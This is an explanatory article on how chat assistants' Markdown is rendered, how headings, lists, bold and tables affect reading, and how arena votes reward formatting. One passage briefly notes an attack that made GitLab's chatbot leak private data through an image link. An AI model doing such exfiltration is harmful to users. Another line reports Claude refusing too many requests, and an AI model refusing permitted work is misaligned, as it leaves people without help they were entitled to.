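# Display context and whether markdown formatting helps users of chat assistants

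## How a chat assistant's answer becomes what the reader sees

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use a large language model to write their answers. The text often contains Markdown, a plain-text notation in which typed symbols stand for formatting. A # at the start of a line marks a heading, a hyphen or a number marks a list item, and two asterisks on each side of a phrase make it bold. ChatGPT's own window shows the formatting in place of the symbols, but in a text message or a programmer's console the reader may see the symbols themselves.

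The model outputs a string of letters, spaces, punctuation marks and line breaks, with no typeface, size or layout. A separate program, the renderer, turns the markup characters (the symbols that carry formatting) into visible formatting. Where no renderer runs, the reader sees the raw text. The same answer can therefore be easy to scan in one place and cluttered in another.

### A notation meant for human eyes

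John Gruber, who writes the technology weblog Daring Fireball, released Markdown in March 2004. Until then, Gruber had written posts in HTML, the tag language of web pages, in which a bold word needs a tag before it and another after it. Daring Fireball's *Dive Into Markdown* (2004) argues that HTML is easy to learn but that prose is uncomfortable to read with the tags in it, so a blogger had to switch repeatedly between writing in one program and previewing the page in a browser. Email needed no preview. People had long ago found ways to show emphasis and lists in plain email, and Markdown borrowed them.

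On the project page, Gruber (2004) defined Markdown as both a way of formatting plain text and a program that converts that text to HTML. He put readability ahead of every other design goal and wanted a Markdown document to be "publishable as-is, as plain text". The 2004 essay compares plain text to the typewritten manuscript of a novel such as *The Great Gatsby*, which has underlining where the printed book has italics but reads much the same.

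If Gruber is right, unrendered Markdown should do little harm. Barker's *John Gruber on Markdown's Success* recounts a later exchange in which Gruber again maintained that a person who doesn't know what Markdown is will still understand text written in it. This is a designer's judgement, and Gruber cites no test with readers. He was thinking of a person writing prose with an occasional link or emphasized word. His claim is much harder to defend for an assistant's answer with nested bullets, a table and a bold phrase in every line.

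Markdown spread far beyond weblogs. Anil Dash, who worked on the blogging software that Gruber used, writes in *How Markdown took over the world* (2026) that within days other programmers had added Markdown to most blogging tools of the time, and that nearly every code project on the hosting site GitHub now contains at least one Markdown file.

### A sample answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get limescale out of a kettle, and the model produces this string:

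```text
# Descaling a kettle

1. **Fill** the kettle with equal parts water and white vinegar.
2. **Boil** it, then let it stand for 30 minutes.
3. **Empty** the kettle and wipe out the loosened scale.

**Rinse the kettle twice before you use it.**
```

The string is 240 characters long, counting spaces and line breaks. Seventeen are markup characters that should disappear on rendering: one # and sixteen asterisks, four for each of the four bold passages. A renderer treats "1." as the start of a numbered list and replaces it with a number of its own, so the reader sees a number whether or not the text is rendered. Under GitHub's specification of Markdown, only the first number in the list affects the numbering, so if the model had typed "1." three times, the reader would still see 1, 2 and 3.

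On a screen that renders Markdown, "Descaling a kettle" appears as a large heading. Three numbered steps follow, usually slightly indented, each with its opening verb in bold. The warning about rinsing comes next, in bold on its own line. To get the same result in HTML, the model would have to write 120 characters of tags, which illustrates Gruber's complaint.

### From prompt to screen

Before the user types anything, a developer has usually written a system prompt, a set of instructions that goes in front of the conversation. A developer is the person or company that builds an application on a model (Anthropic's word is "operator"). In an AI company's own app, the company writes the prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude website and mobile apps put such a prompt at the start of every conversation. It gives the model the current date, for instance, and encourages it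 to put code in Markdown. Anthropic's updates to this prompt do not apply to the API, the interface through which a developer's program sends text to a model and receives text back. The same question about a kettle may therefore get differently formatted answers on the Claude website and through the API, even from the same model, because the model receives different text along with the question.

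The application sends the instructions and the user's message to the model together. OpenAI trains its models to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's. The request normally doesn't describe the display. OpenAI's simplest example of a request contains only the name of a model and a one-line instruction to write a bedtime story, with no indication of whether the answer will go to a web page, a phone or a loudspeaker. Unless someone adds that information to the prompt, the model uses its default formatting. OpenAI has sometimes chosen that default to account for the missing information. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* explains that GPT-5 leaves Markdown out of its final answers in the API by default because some developers' applications may not render it.

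The model's answer comes back to the application as a string inside a larger package of data. A line break appears there as a backslash followed by the letter n, so the kettle answer would begin `# Descaling a kettle\n\n1. **Fill**`. Usually the string arrives in pieces, because the application receives the text while the model is still generating it. Chrome for Developers' *How LLMs stream responses* (2025), part of Google's documentation for web programmers, shows two real responses from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Asked for a long joke, the model returned plain sentences and line breaks. Asked for a short piece of code that tells even numbers from odd, it returned the code between Markdown's code markers, then the word "Explanation" between double asterisks, then a numbered list. One of the bold phrases started in one piece and ended in the next.

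The application can then show the string as it is, delete the markdown symbols, convert them to another notation, pass the text to software that reads it aloud, or pass it to a renderer.

A renderer that follows GitHub's specification can work in two passes. The first finds the blocks of text, which in the kettle answer are a heading, a numbered list and a paragraph. The second looks inside the blocks for smaller marks and finds the four bold passages. The renderer then typically writes HTML, which the browser draws. This is harder while the answer is still arriving. A piece of text that contains only an asterisk could be the start of a list item, an italic phrase or a bold one, so the renderer has to hold it back until more text shows which it is (Chrome for Developers, *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses*, 2025). Tables cause a similar problem. Willison (2026), a programmer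 who blogs about language models, relays the software developer Will McGugan's observation that the first row of a table looks like an ordinary paragraph until the whole row has arrived, when the renderer has to turn the paragraph into a table.

Applications also have reasons to restrict some formatting for security. Chrome for Developers advises programmers to treat a model's output as untrusted, since an attacker can get a model to write harmful code that the browser would run. Willison describes an attack on GitLab's chatbot that used an image link in an answer to send private data to an outside server. GitLab responded by limiting which links and images the chatbot's answers could contain.

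The path ends at the surface, where the answer reaches a person. The surface may be a chat window, a terminal, a text message, or a loudspeaker.

Two programs that both render Markdown can still show the same text differently. Gruber's description left many details open, such as how far to indent a list within a list, and by 2014 dozens of programs had filled the gaps in their own ways. That year a group that included people from GitHub, Reddit and Stack Overflow started CommonMark, a precise specification with tests for checking any renderer. GitHub (2017) adopted CommonMark and added features its users already relied on, including tables, strikethrough and task lists. Assistants' tables use GitHub's extension, so a renderer that supports only CommonMark will show them as rows of words and vertical bars. Some messaging apps depart further from the original, which annoys Gruber, who singles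 out Slack and WhatsApp in *Yours Truly on The Vergecast* (2026).

Gruber counts the lack of a single Markdown among the reasons for its success, and the differences between versions are mostly a nuisance for human writers. CommonMark's founders thought it more serious that nothing in Markdown counts as an error. A renderer prints any mark it doesn't support as ordinary text, without a warning. A blogger will notice this when looking at the page, but a model normally can't see the page, so the reader is often the first to notice.

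### Why models write Markdown

There are two common explanations for why models use Markdown, and the first has much better evidence. The first is the training text. Language models learn by predicting text from very large collections, which draw on sites such as GitHub and Stack Exchange, where people write in Markdown. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, before any training as an assistant. It produced 28 Markdown features (headings, bullets, bold phrases and numbered lists) across ten essays, so a model can pick up the habit from its training text alone, although nobody has published a figure for how much of that text is Markdown. The second explanation is training on human preferences, in which people rate answers and the company trains the model towards the kind they rate highly. Freeburg argues that this training strengthens the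 habit because raters like visible structure, but this is conjecture that the paper did not test. In its only before-and-after comparison, the assistant version of the same Llama model used less Markdown, with 5 features in ten essays. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because turning a model into an assistant involves other kinds of training too. The habit also varies a lot between models from one company. In Freeburg's essay test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced about six features per 1,000 words and the later GPT-5.4 produced none, yet according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the newer GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists, tables and Markdown.

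### Three separate questions

When people complain about the formatting of an assistant's answer, they may mean any of three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Whether the surface renders the markup depends on the software, and anyone can check this for the kettle answer by looking for seventeen stray symbols.

The right structure depends on the content. A numbered list suits instructions for descaling a kettle because the steps have a fixed order. An explanation of why hard water leaves scale is a chain of causes, and a writer who splits it into bullets is likely to lose the words that connect one cause to the next.

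Formatting can display correctly and still not suit the conversation. If someone tells an assistant about a miserable week and adds that now even the kettle has furred up, a reply with descaling steps, a heading and a bold warning would be odd, even though the steps would be correct and the chat window would render them perfectly. A better renderer can't fix that, and a well-judged list doesn't help a reader whose phone shows the asterisks.

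## What headings, lists and bold text do for someone reading on a screen

Formatting is most likely to help in a chat window that renders it correctly. Even there, whether it helps readers more than plain paragraphs would depends on its purpose. Researchers have measured at least four outcomes: how fast people find a fact, how much they remember later, whether they understand an explanation well enough to use it, and how much they like the text. Formatting can improve one of these without improving the others. For example, bold type may help someone remember a term without making the explanation around it clearer, and people may like a formatted page without learning more from it.

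Most of the experiments are older than chatbots and used textbook passages or web pages. Psychologists who study reading call headings, numbering, bold type and similar cues "signals". Lorch's 1989 review of this research, *Text-Signaling Devices and Their Effects on Reading and Memory Processes*, defines a signal as a device that emphasizes part of a text's content or structure without adding content. The sample answer about the kettle fits this definition, since its instructions are complete without the heading, numbers and bold.

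### Scanning a page

Much of the usual advice about writing for screens goes back to the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen. In *How Users Read on the Web* (1997), he reported that 79% of test users always scanned any new page they came to and only 16% read word by word. He concluded that writers should use highlighted keywords, informative subheadings, bulleted lists and one idea per paragraph. A typical formatted answer from a chat assistant follows this advice closely.

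That year Nielsen and his colleague John Morkes also compared five versions of a website about places to visit in Nebraska. The control version was promotional text in ordinary paragraphs. Three versions each made one change, using shorter text, scannable text or neutral language, and the fifth made all three changes. One passage of the scannable version presented six attractions and their visitor numbers in a bulleted list instead of a sentence. They reported in *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective* that measured usability was 58% higher than the control for the concise version, 47% higher for the scannable one, 27% higher for the neutral one and 124% higher for the combined one.

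Cutting words helped somewhat more than adding structure. The three separate gains add up to 132%, close to the 124% for the combined version, which suggests that shortening a text and making it scannable are largely separate improvements. An assistant that adds bullets to a long answer without shortening it makes only the second improvement.

These percentages are for a single overall score, so they don't show whether the scannable version helped people find facts, remember them or enjoy the site. The material also suited lists, because six places with their visitor numbers naturally form one. Visitors to a tourism page also have to decide whether it is worth reading. Someone who has just asked a chat assistant how to descale a kettle already knows what the answer is about. They may still scan it, but probably for one detail, such as how long to leave the vinegar in.

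Some people may not read a dense answer at all. ODPHP's *Display Content Clearly on the Page*, guidance from the US government's health promotion office, warns that web users with limited literacy skills skip walls of text, long sentences and paragraphs of more than three lines, and it recommends short lists. If this is right, laboratory experiments may understate how much formatting helps these readers, since participants read the text because they were asked to.

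### What signals do for learning

The broadest evidence on memory and understanding comes from a meta-analysis by Schneider, Beege, Nebel and Rey, which pooled 103 studies with 12,201 participants. The studies compared learning materials with and without signals. Clearing House Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018), a German review for teachers, summarizes the meta-analysis. It expressed each effect as g, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations.

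Signals improved recall by 0.53 standard deviations, so about 70% of the people who had them remembered more than the average person without them. They improved transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to a new problem, by a smaller 0.33 standard deviations. Transfer is the closest of these measures to understanding an argument.

Those figures include arrows on diagrams and other cues that a chat assistant doesn't normally produce. For headings, bold words and similar aids within text, the effect was 0.71 on recall and 0.35 on transfer. The recall figure comes from 57 comparisons and the transfer figure from nine, so researchers know much more about how these aids affect memory than how they affect understanding.

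Signals also made people spend longer on the material (g = 0.30), which may explain part of the gain in memory. The extra time is fine for a student before an exam but less welcome to someone who asked an assistant a quick question. In mathematics, signals had almost no effect on either measure, which Schneider's team attributed to the abstract content and the small amount of text. The participants were mostly university students, who account for 108 of the 139 comparisons of recall.

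Other summaries are less positive. *Is it not too redundant?*, a 2026 paper on software tutorials, cites a pooled analysis of five meta-analyses on signalling that found a small overall effect. Researchers also disagree about who benefits. The same paper describes a pattern in which help meant for beginners loses its value for people who already know the subject. Clearing House Unterricht reads the 2018 results as evidence against this pattern, because people with more prior knowledge gained at least as much as those with less. A rule such as "format more for novices" would be hard to justify on this evidence.

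### Headings

A heading names a part of a text and makes it easy to spot, which is most useful to someone who wants only that part. Lorch describes an experiment by Hartley and Trueman in which people found the answer to a specific question faster when the text had headings, whether or not they had read the text before. He reports a consistent but modest benefit for memory.

An ordinary sentence can also announce a topic, so it is less obvious how much of this comes from the look of a heading and how much from its words. Lorch, Lemarié and Chen tested this with 134 students in *Signaling topic structure via headings or preview sentences* (2013). Each student read a text about energy of roughly 1,400 to 1,500 words, with three main topics and 13 subtopics. One version had a heading for each topic, and the other gave the same information in a preview sentence, such as one saying that air pollution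 was among the environmental problems.

Students who saw headings later recalled an average of 4.33 subtopics, against 3.15 for those who saw preview sentences, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The headings group also scored slightly higher on 13 questions about details, 5.51 against 5.21, but that difference was not reliable.

Headings had less of an advantage over preview sentences when readers had a reason to look for structure. In a further experiment, 120 students had to outline a similar text with 17 topics. Their outlines included an average of 14.28 topics when the text had headings, 12.95 when it had preview sentences and 10.45 when it had neither. The gap between headings and no signals was large (1.16 standard deviations), but the gap between headings and preview sentences was too small to be reliable. Lorch and colleagues explain the results of both experiments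 by saying that readers notice headings even when they aren't looking for structure, and that preview sentences work nearly as well when they are.

Chatbot answers are usually much shorter than these texts. The energy texts had 16 headings in about 1,400 words, or about one every 90 words. The kettle answer has one heading for 36 words of instructions, and that heading only repeats the user's question. The whole answer is visible at once, so readers don't need help finding part of it. In *Effects of Organizational Signals on Free Recall of Expository Text*, Lorch and Lorch gave students texts with and without headings, overviews and summaries. These signals had no effect on recall when the topics had a simple structure, but when the structure was complex, they changed which parts students recalled and how students organized those parts.

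Headings can also harm a short answer. Three paragraphs with a heading each look like three separate topics, and the writer can easily leave out the sentences connecting them. Lorch and colleagues advise writers to save headings for important junctures and use ordinary sentences at minor ones, partly because readers who attend to structure may attend less to content. In their own experiment, though, students who had headings did just as well on the details as those who didn't. The better reason to leave headings out of a short answer is that they add little to it.

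### Numbered and bulleted lists

Someone following the kettle instructions has to boil the kettle, leave it for half an hour and then come back. With numbered steps, they can go straight to step 3 when they return, whereas with a paragraph they would have to reread some of it to find their place.

Numbers can also help people remember what they read. Lorch describes an experiment he and Chen published in 1986, in which people read numbered sentences more slowly than the same sentences without numbers, but recalled more of them when asked to write down everything they could. The numbers did not improve recall when the experimenters gave a hint for each item. Lorch's explanation is that the numbers gave readers a plan for searching their memory. Someone who remembers that there were three steps, but can think of only two, knows to keep looking.

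In *Using Lists to Improve Text Access*, Seki compared lists that set each item apart with lists that ran on continuously, and found that readers recalled the separated items better. In a further experiment on a computer screen, the separate layout let readers go back to individual points. Lorch cites evidence that people found information in a short technical text faster when indentation and line breaks divided it into meaningful units.

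The most direct comparison of bullets with prose comes from five experiments on health flyers, direct-mail letters and recipes. The researchers presented the same items either as a bulleted list or as a series within a paragraph. In three of the experiments, people recalled the items better from the bullets, though the benefit was weaker when the items were unlike each other. In two, people who saw bullets recalled less of the text around the list. In another two, they rated the text more favourably.

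At least some of the benefit of a list may therefore come from drawing attention away from the surrounding sentences. This is a problem for the kettle answer, which puts its warning about rinsing below the list. The warning is in bold to compensate, but rinsing is the next thing to do, so it would be better as step 4, where it would need no bold.

### An explanation in bullets and in prose

Now suppose the user asks why the kettle gets limescale in the first place. An assistant might answer with bullets:

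- Hard water contains dissolved calcium and bicarbonate.
- Boiling drives off carbon dioxide.
- Calcium carbonate hardly dissolves in water.
- Scale builds up on the heating element.

Or it might answer in prose:

> Hard water contains dissolved calcium and bicarbonate. Boiling breaks the bicarbonate down into carbonate and carbon dioxide, which escapes. The carbonate combines with the calcium to form calcium carbonate, which hardly dissolves in water, so it builds up as a solid on the heating element.

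Every bullet is true, and the list is half as long as the prose, at 25 words against 50. Someone who only wanted to know what is in hard water would find it faster in the list. But the list doesn't connect the carbon dioxide to the scale. Readers who know some chemistry can fill the gap, while others will see four separate facts. If the user then asks why a jug of the same water in the fridge stays clear, they can work out the answer from the prose but not from the bullets. Without the heat, much less of the bicarbonate turns into carbonate.

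Lorch's definition helps explain why lists of steps and lists of causes work so differently. Lorch did not count words such as "because" as signals, since they carry part of the meaning. An experimenter can remove headings from a text by deleting them, but has to rewrite sentences to remove the logical connections. In the kettle instructions, the numbers hold nearly all of the structure, so little is lost when the words between the steps disappear. The explanation loses its structure without those words, because they show how its points are connected.

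A list encourages writers to leave out connecting words such as "because", since list items are usually short and make sense alone, and a sentence that depends on the one before it looks odd as a separate bullet. Markdown doesn't require this, and a bullet can begin with "because" or run to three sentences. Numbering a list of causes would help only a little, because it would show their order but not that one brings about the next.

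None of the list experiments above appears to have tested text that explains a chain of causes, so the harm bullets do here is inferred, not measured. Some evidence suggests that formatting can help people understand an explanation when it leaves the prose intact. Lorch describes studies by Mayer and colleagues, who added a combination of signals to scientific texts to bring out the main concepts and the relations between them. Readers got better at solving problems based on the text, but not at recognizing individual facts.

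Beege, Nebel and colleagues found the same pattern in *The effect of signaling in dependence on the extraneous cognitive load* (2020). They gave 138 university students a 1,340-word text about tsunamis, with the key concepts and facts highlighted in red for half of the students. After 25 minutes of other tasks, the students who had seen the highlighting scored about 1.4 points higher out of 23 on questions that applied the material to new situations. The highlighting accounted for about 5% of the variation in those scores, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. It made no difference on questions about what the text had stated outright.

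The meta-analysis found the reverse, with memory gaining more than transfer, even though the same four researchers did both. Beege and colleagues suggest that the basic facts in the tsunami text were easy enough to remember without help. They also found that the marking helped only students who already knew something about tsunamis. Both sets of experiments added cues to a connected explanation. An assistant that turns an explanation into bullets changes the text itself, so the results for marked-up prose may not hold.

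### Bold

A bold word stands out because the words around it look different, so it stands out less as more of them are bolded. In the experiments that Lorch reviewed, underlining, colour and capitals usually improved memory for the marked words, while memory for the unmarked words usually stayed the same or got worse. This trade-off is worthwhile if the marked words are the ones that matter.

There is no clear threshold for how much bold is too much. Lorch noticed that every experiment that found no benefit had marked a fairly large share of the text, usually between 17% and 46% of the words. But one experiment that marked 46% did find a benefit, and the tsunami study marked 23.5%. Elaborate marking systems seem to be worse than simple ones. In two studies that used four or five kinds of marking for different kinds of content, people tended to remember less of everything, marked or not.

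By this measure, the kettle answer uses a lot of bold. Eleven of the 36 words below the heading (31%) are bold. Three of them are the verbs "Fill", "Boil" and "Empty", which already stand out because each starts a numbered line. If the verbs weren't bold, the warning would be the only bold text in the answer, so even someone skimming would notice it.

The benefit of highlighting also depends on who chooses the words. Across 36 published articles, text that instructors had highlighted in advance improved both memory and comprehension by 0.44 standard deviations. Students' own highlighting improved memory but not comprehension, presumably because students often didn't know what was important and instructors did. A model that bolds the first few words of every bullet is choosing them by position, so its bolding probably won't help readers as much as the instructors' highlighting did.

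### Tables

A table suits comparison because each entry has two labels, its row and its column. Someone comparing three kettles by price, capacity and weight can read down the price column. In prose, the same nine figures would be spread over several sentences, and the reader would have to remember one price while looking for the next.

Tables aren't on Lorch's list of signals, and they don't really fit his definition, because position in a table carries content. Without the grid, a reader may not know which figure is the weight. The 2018 meta-analysis didn't treat tables as a separate type of signal either. The experiments on signalling therefore can't show how much tables help, although it's easy to see why one might help in a comparison like this one.

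Tables have a similar drawback to bullets. A cell has room for a number or a few words, but not for "the cheapest, unless you have to buy filters for it". If the choice depends on a condition like that, the writer will either leave it out or shorten it to a phrase that the reader has to decode. Comparing two kettles that differ only in price takes one sentence and doesn't need a table.

### People using chatbots

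Nielsen Norman Group, the usability consultancy that Nielsen co-founded, has observed people using chatbots. Its article *Product-Specific GenAI Needs to Write for the Web* describes a study of AI features inside other products, such as the car seller Carvana's assistant and Instagram's AI search. It reports that their text often broke basic rules of web writing, and recommends chunking, bullet points and other formatting to make text easier to scan. *10 Guidelines for Designing Your Site's AI Chatbots* (Kenderova, Rosala and Kohler, 2026), also based on observations of real users, reports that small design decisions had a large effect on whether people relied on a site's chatbot.

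*Site AI Chatbots*, a second-hand summary, describes a study in which nine people each tried two or three of eight chatbots on company websites. They skipped greetings and typed short requests, as if into a search engine. One asked the chatbot of the hardware chain Home Depot whether the store sold pavers. The participants wanted scannable answers straight away, without pleasantries.

Observations like these show what annoys people and why, but nine participants are too few to show how common a reaction is, and nobody in such a study reads the same answer in two formats. People who ask for scannable answers on a shop's website may also mostly want short ones. The best answer to a question about pavers, for example, is "yes" with a link, which needs no formatting. This preference may not extend to explanations that people read to learn something.

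General-purpose assistants use a lot of formatting. *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) counted the structural elements in ChatGPT's answers across a set of conversations. The average answer contained 10.6 bold passages, 6.8 bullet points, 2.6 headings and 1.9 numbered points, or about 22 elements. In one conversation, the average was 64.8 bold passages per answer. The researchers used the total as a measure of readability and clarity because headings and bullets can aid comprehension. This measure assumes that formatting helps readers rather than testing whether it does, so an answer with 60 bold phrases would score far higher than a clear paragraph with no formatting, which would score zero.

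No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have changed only the formatting of a chatbot's answer and then tested what people understood. Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could give people the explanation of limescale with the same wording in paragraphs or in bullets, time them as they looked for a fact, and then ask why the jug in the fridge stays clear. A third version with the connecting words removed would show how much of any loss of understanding comes from the layout and how much from the missing words. For now, the large datasets on formatted chatbot answers record which answer people preferred, not how well they understood it.

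## What users' votes say about formatted answers

Most of the data about which formatted answers people prefer comes from chatbot arenas, websites where visitors compare two anonymous models. The best known is Arena, originally called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena. A visitor types any question, and both models answer it side by side. According to Arena, the visitor can then keep chatting or vote for the better model, and the models' names appear only after the vote.

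Users vote on the whole answer, so a single vote can't show whether formatting decided it. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle and votes for numbered steps with bold verbs over a plain paragraph. The user may have preferred the layout, or the paragraph may have left out the rinsing. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many thousands of votes.

### Separating style from the model

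Arenas usually turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each chatbot a strength score, and the gap between two scores determines how often one should beat the other. To allow for style, researchers add terms for the differences between the two answers:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = (\beta_i - \beta_j) + w_{\text{length}}\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + w_{\text{bold}}\,\Delta_{\text{bold}} + w_{\text{lists}}\,\Delta_{\text{lists}} + w_{\text{headers}}\,\Delta_{\text{headers}}$$

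P is the probability that answer i beats answer j, and the left side is the log-odds of that result. A 60% chance means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 1.5. Each β is a model's strength. Each Δ is the amount of a feature in answer i minus the amount in answer j, measured in standard deviations, and each w is that feature's weight. A program finds the strengths and weights that together best fit the votes.

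In an invented example, model A has a strength of 0.30 and model B has a strength of 0.50. The style weights are 0.10 each for length and bold, and 0.05 each for lists and headers. If the two answers have the same length and formatting, the log-odds for A are −0.20, and A wins 45% of the time. If A's answer is instead one standard deviation longer than B's, with two standard deviations more bold text, one standard deviation more lists, and the same number of headers, style adds 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35. The log-odds rise to 0.15, and A wins 54% of the time. If A's answers usually looked like this, a ranking that ignored style would put A first, while the adjusted ranking would put B first.

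The program can estimate the weights only because models format some answers heavily and others lightly. If A always used the same amount of extra formatting, nobody could tell from its votes how much of its success came from strength and how much from style. The variation in formatting isn't random, which causes most of the difficulties below.

### The first adjustment, in 2024

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compared some of its answers with those of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks. Style was not the only difference, since Claude also refused slightly too many requests.

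LMSYS, the group that ran the arena, then added four style features to its ranking: length, headers, bold and lists (*Does style matter?*, 2024). It used relative differences, so 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) count for a lot in a 20-token answer and very little in a 500-token one. Length had a weight of 0.249, far above lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold (0.019). When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to have more lists.

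GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th after the full adjustment, and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational, and it planned randomized trials of length and markdown. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025), a follow-up, added the emotional tone of answers to the adjustment but was still observational.

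### The French study

The most detailed analysis so far uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. It requires no account, and schools and universities use it widely. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the arena had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Zilinskas, who works on the arena, then analysed the votes with two researchers from Université Paris Dauphine.

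Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, started with 137,293 French-language votes that had a clear winner. Their main analysis of formatting covers 137,113 of these votes and 116 models. To measure only what a voter could have seen, they removed any hidden reasoning that a model had produced before its answer. They also removed text written after the vote, which was present in 11% of cases.

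They counted five kinds of formatting: bold passages, headers, list items, code blocks and emoji. They also measured each answer's length and seven properties of its language, including readability, sentence length and vocabulary variety. The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All the figures are adjusted for the strength of the model that wrote the answer.

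| Feature | Measured alone | With the other four kinds of formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

These differences are modest. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, 19% higher odds mean winning about 54% of the time, and 11% higher odds mean about 53%. The figures are per standard deviation, which depends on how much the answers in the dataset differ, so they don't show the effect of adding one more bold phrase.

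The estimates mostly shrink from left to right because the features overlap. An answer with headers usually has bold and lists too, so an estimate for headers alone includes the effects of all three. Length overlaps with formatting in the same way. The overlap affects the estimate for lists most, and their final 1.7% is too small to distinguish from zero, as is the 0.8% for code blocks in the middle column. The data don't establish that voters are indifferent to lists, because they include too few long, bold-heavy answers without lists.

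The estimates for bold and variety of vocabulary changed least as the researchers varied the analysis. They measured variety as the share of different words in each run of 50. One standard deviation more variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a larger increase than for any kind of formatting. Variety is almost unrelated to answer length, though it may partly reflect technical terms. Both results held when the researchers excluded votes where users had picked the models themselves, leaving only randomly paired models.

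Length itself was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning overall. The increase was 44.6% among shorter answers and only 6.3% among longer ones. Half the answers had more than 691 tokens, so for much of this dataset extra length was only weakly associated with winning.

Bold had the smallest weight of the four features in LMSYS's 2024 analysis, but the largest of the five kinds of formatting in the analysis by Zilinskas and colleagues. They caution that the two sets of weights aren't comparable, because LMSYS used relative differences and they used raw ones. The two analyses also differ in their models, languages and voters. The size of any single weight, or even the order of the features, is therefore a poor guide to how to format an answer.

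### Different requests

The researchers also used keywords to sort the opening questions roughly by task, though about a third fitted no category. Bold text was associated with winning in eight of the nine categories, most strongly for advice (+38.9%) and summaries (+34.7%). The exception was translation, where the estimate was negative but uncertain. Voters seem to reward code blocks when the answer calls for code, since code blocks were associated with winning when the user wanted code (+13.1%) and with losing when the user wanted a piece of writing (−6.1%).

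Across 44,870 votes on requests for an explanation, answers with one standard deviation more list items had 14.4% higher odds of winning. Explanation was the only task where lists were clearly associated with winning. Yet a bulleted explanation can easily lose the words that connect a cause to its effect, as in the limescale example. Voters may prefer lists in explanations even when the lists don't help them understand, or the answers with lists may have been more complete, since this part of the analysis didn't control for length.

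### Longer conversations

About 89% of the votes came after a single question and answer. In the rest, the user had sent at least two messages before voting, and bold, headers and code blocks were less strongly linked to winning. One standard deviation more bold went with 30.1% higher odds of winning after one exchange and 7.4% higher odds after two or more. The increase fell from 11.1% to 6.8% for headers and from 5.0% to 0.8% for code blocks. It barely changed for lists and rose slightly for emoji. When the researchers also allowed for length and language, the increase for bold still fell, from 15.8% to 3.1%, while the figure for variety of vocabulary changed little.

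Zilinskas and colleagues hypothesize that bold and headers help a voter find the main points of a first answer, when the voter has little else to judge the model by. After several exchanges, the voter also knows whether the model follows instructions and accepts corrections. Research on signalling doesn't directly support this hypothesis, since learners who already knew the subject gained as much from signals as those who didn't.

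The drop for bold may come from how formatting was counted. It was added up over the whole conversation, so a large difference in bold could come from an early answer that the voter had half forgotten. Length was added up in the same way, though, and its association with winning fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, a change within the margin of error. People who continue a conversation may also differ from those who vote at once, or have harder questions. Users chose when to vote, so the comparison can't show that a longer conversation makes anyone care less about bold.

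### Changes in rank

Adjusting for formatting mostly preserved the overall order of the 116 models (the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.985), but some models moved a long way. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When the researchers also adjusted for length and language, 36 models moved at least ten places.

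Compar:IA's public ranking, which adjusts for length and formatting by default, changed even more. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th without the adjustment and 1st with it. Many people would find first place more believable, but this only shows that the adjusted ranking agrees with their existing opinion of the model.

A better check is to compare the rankings with tests that don't depend on votes, as Zilinskas and colleagues did with seven tests of ability in areas such as science, mathematics and programming. On all seven, the ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well with the test scores than the raw ranking did. For a combined index of many tests, the correlation was 0.703 after adjustment and 0.717 before. None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance, and the tests covered only 10 to 38 of the models. Still, the adjustment didn't improve the agreement,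 as one would expect it to if it removed mostly superficial appeal.

### Two readings of the votes

Formatting may make answers more useful, since bold and headers help people find what they need. In that case, voters are right to reward it, and an adjusted ranking penalizes models for writing well. Alternatively, formatting may make an answer look careful and complete whether or not it is. Voters then choose worse answers because of how they look, and the adjustment corrects that error.

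Some evidence fits each reading. Models that format more have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but those ratings come from the same votes. The results for code blocks suggest that voters notice whether formatting suits the request. On the other side, voters are not very good at noticing errors. An analysis Arena published in July 2026 checked more than two million factual claims in models' answers and found only a weak correlation between how much people liked a model and how accurate it was. This shows that people can prefer inaccurate answers, but not that formatting is the reason.

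Arena says that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because formatting and prose are part of communicating well, but it worries that an attractive answer may hide mistakes. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes a ranking users can switch on that gives accuracy a weight of 25%. This addresses the problem more directly than subtracting points for bold text, since a well-formatted answer loses nothing if its claims are true.

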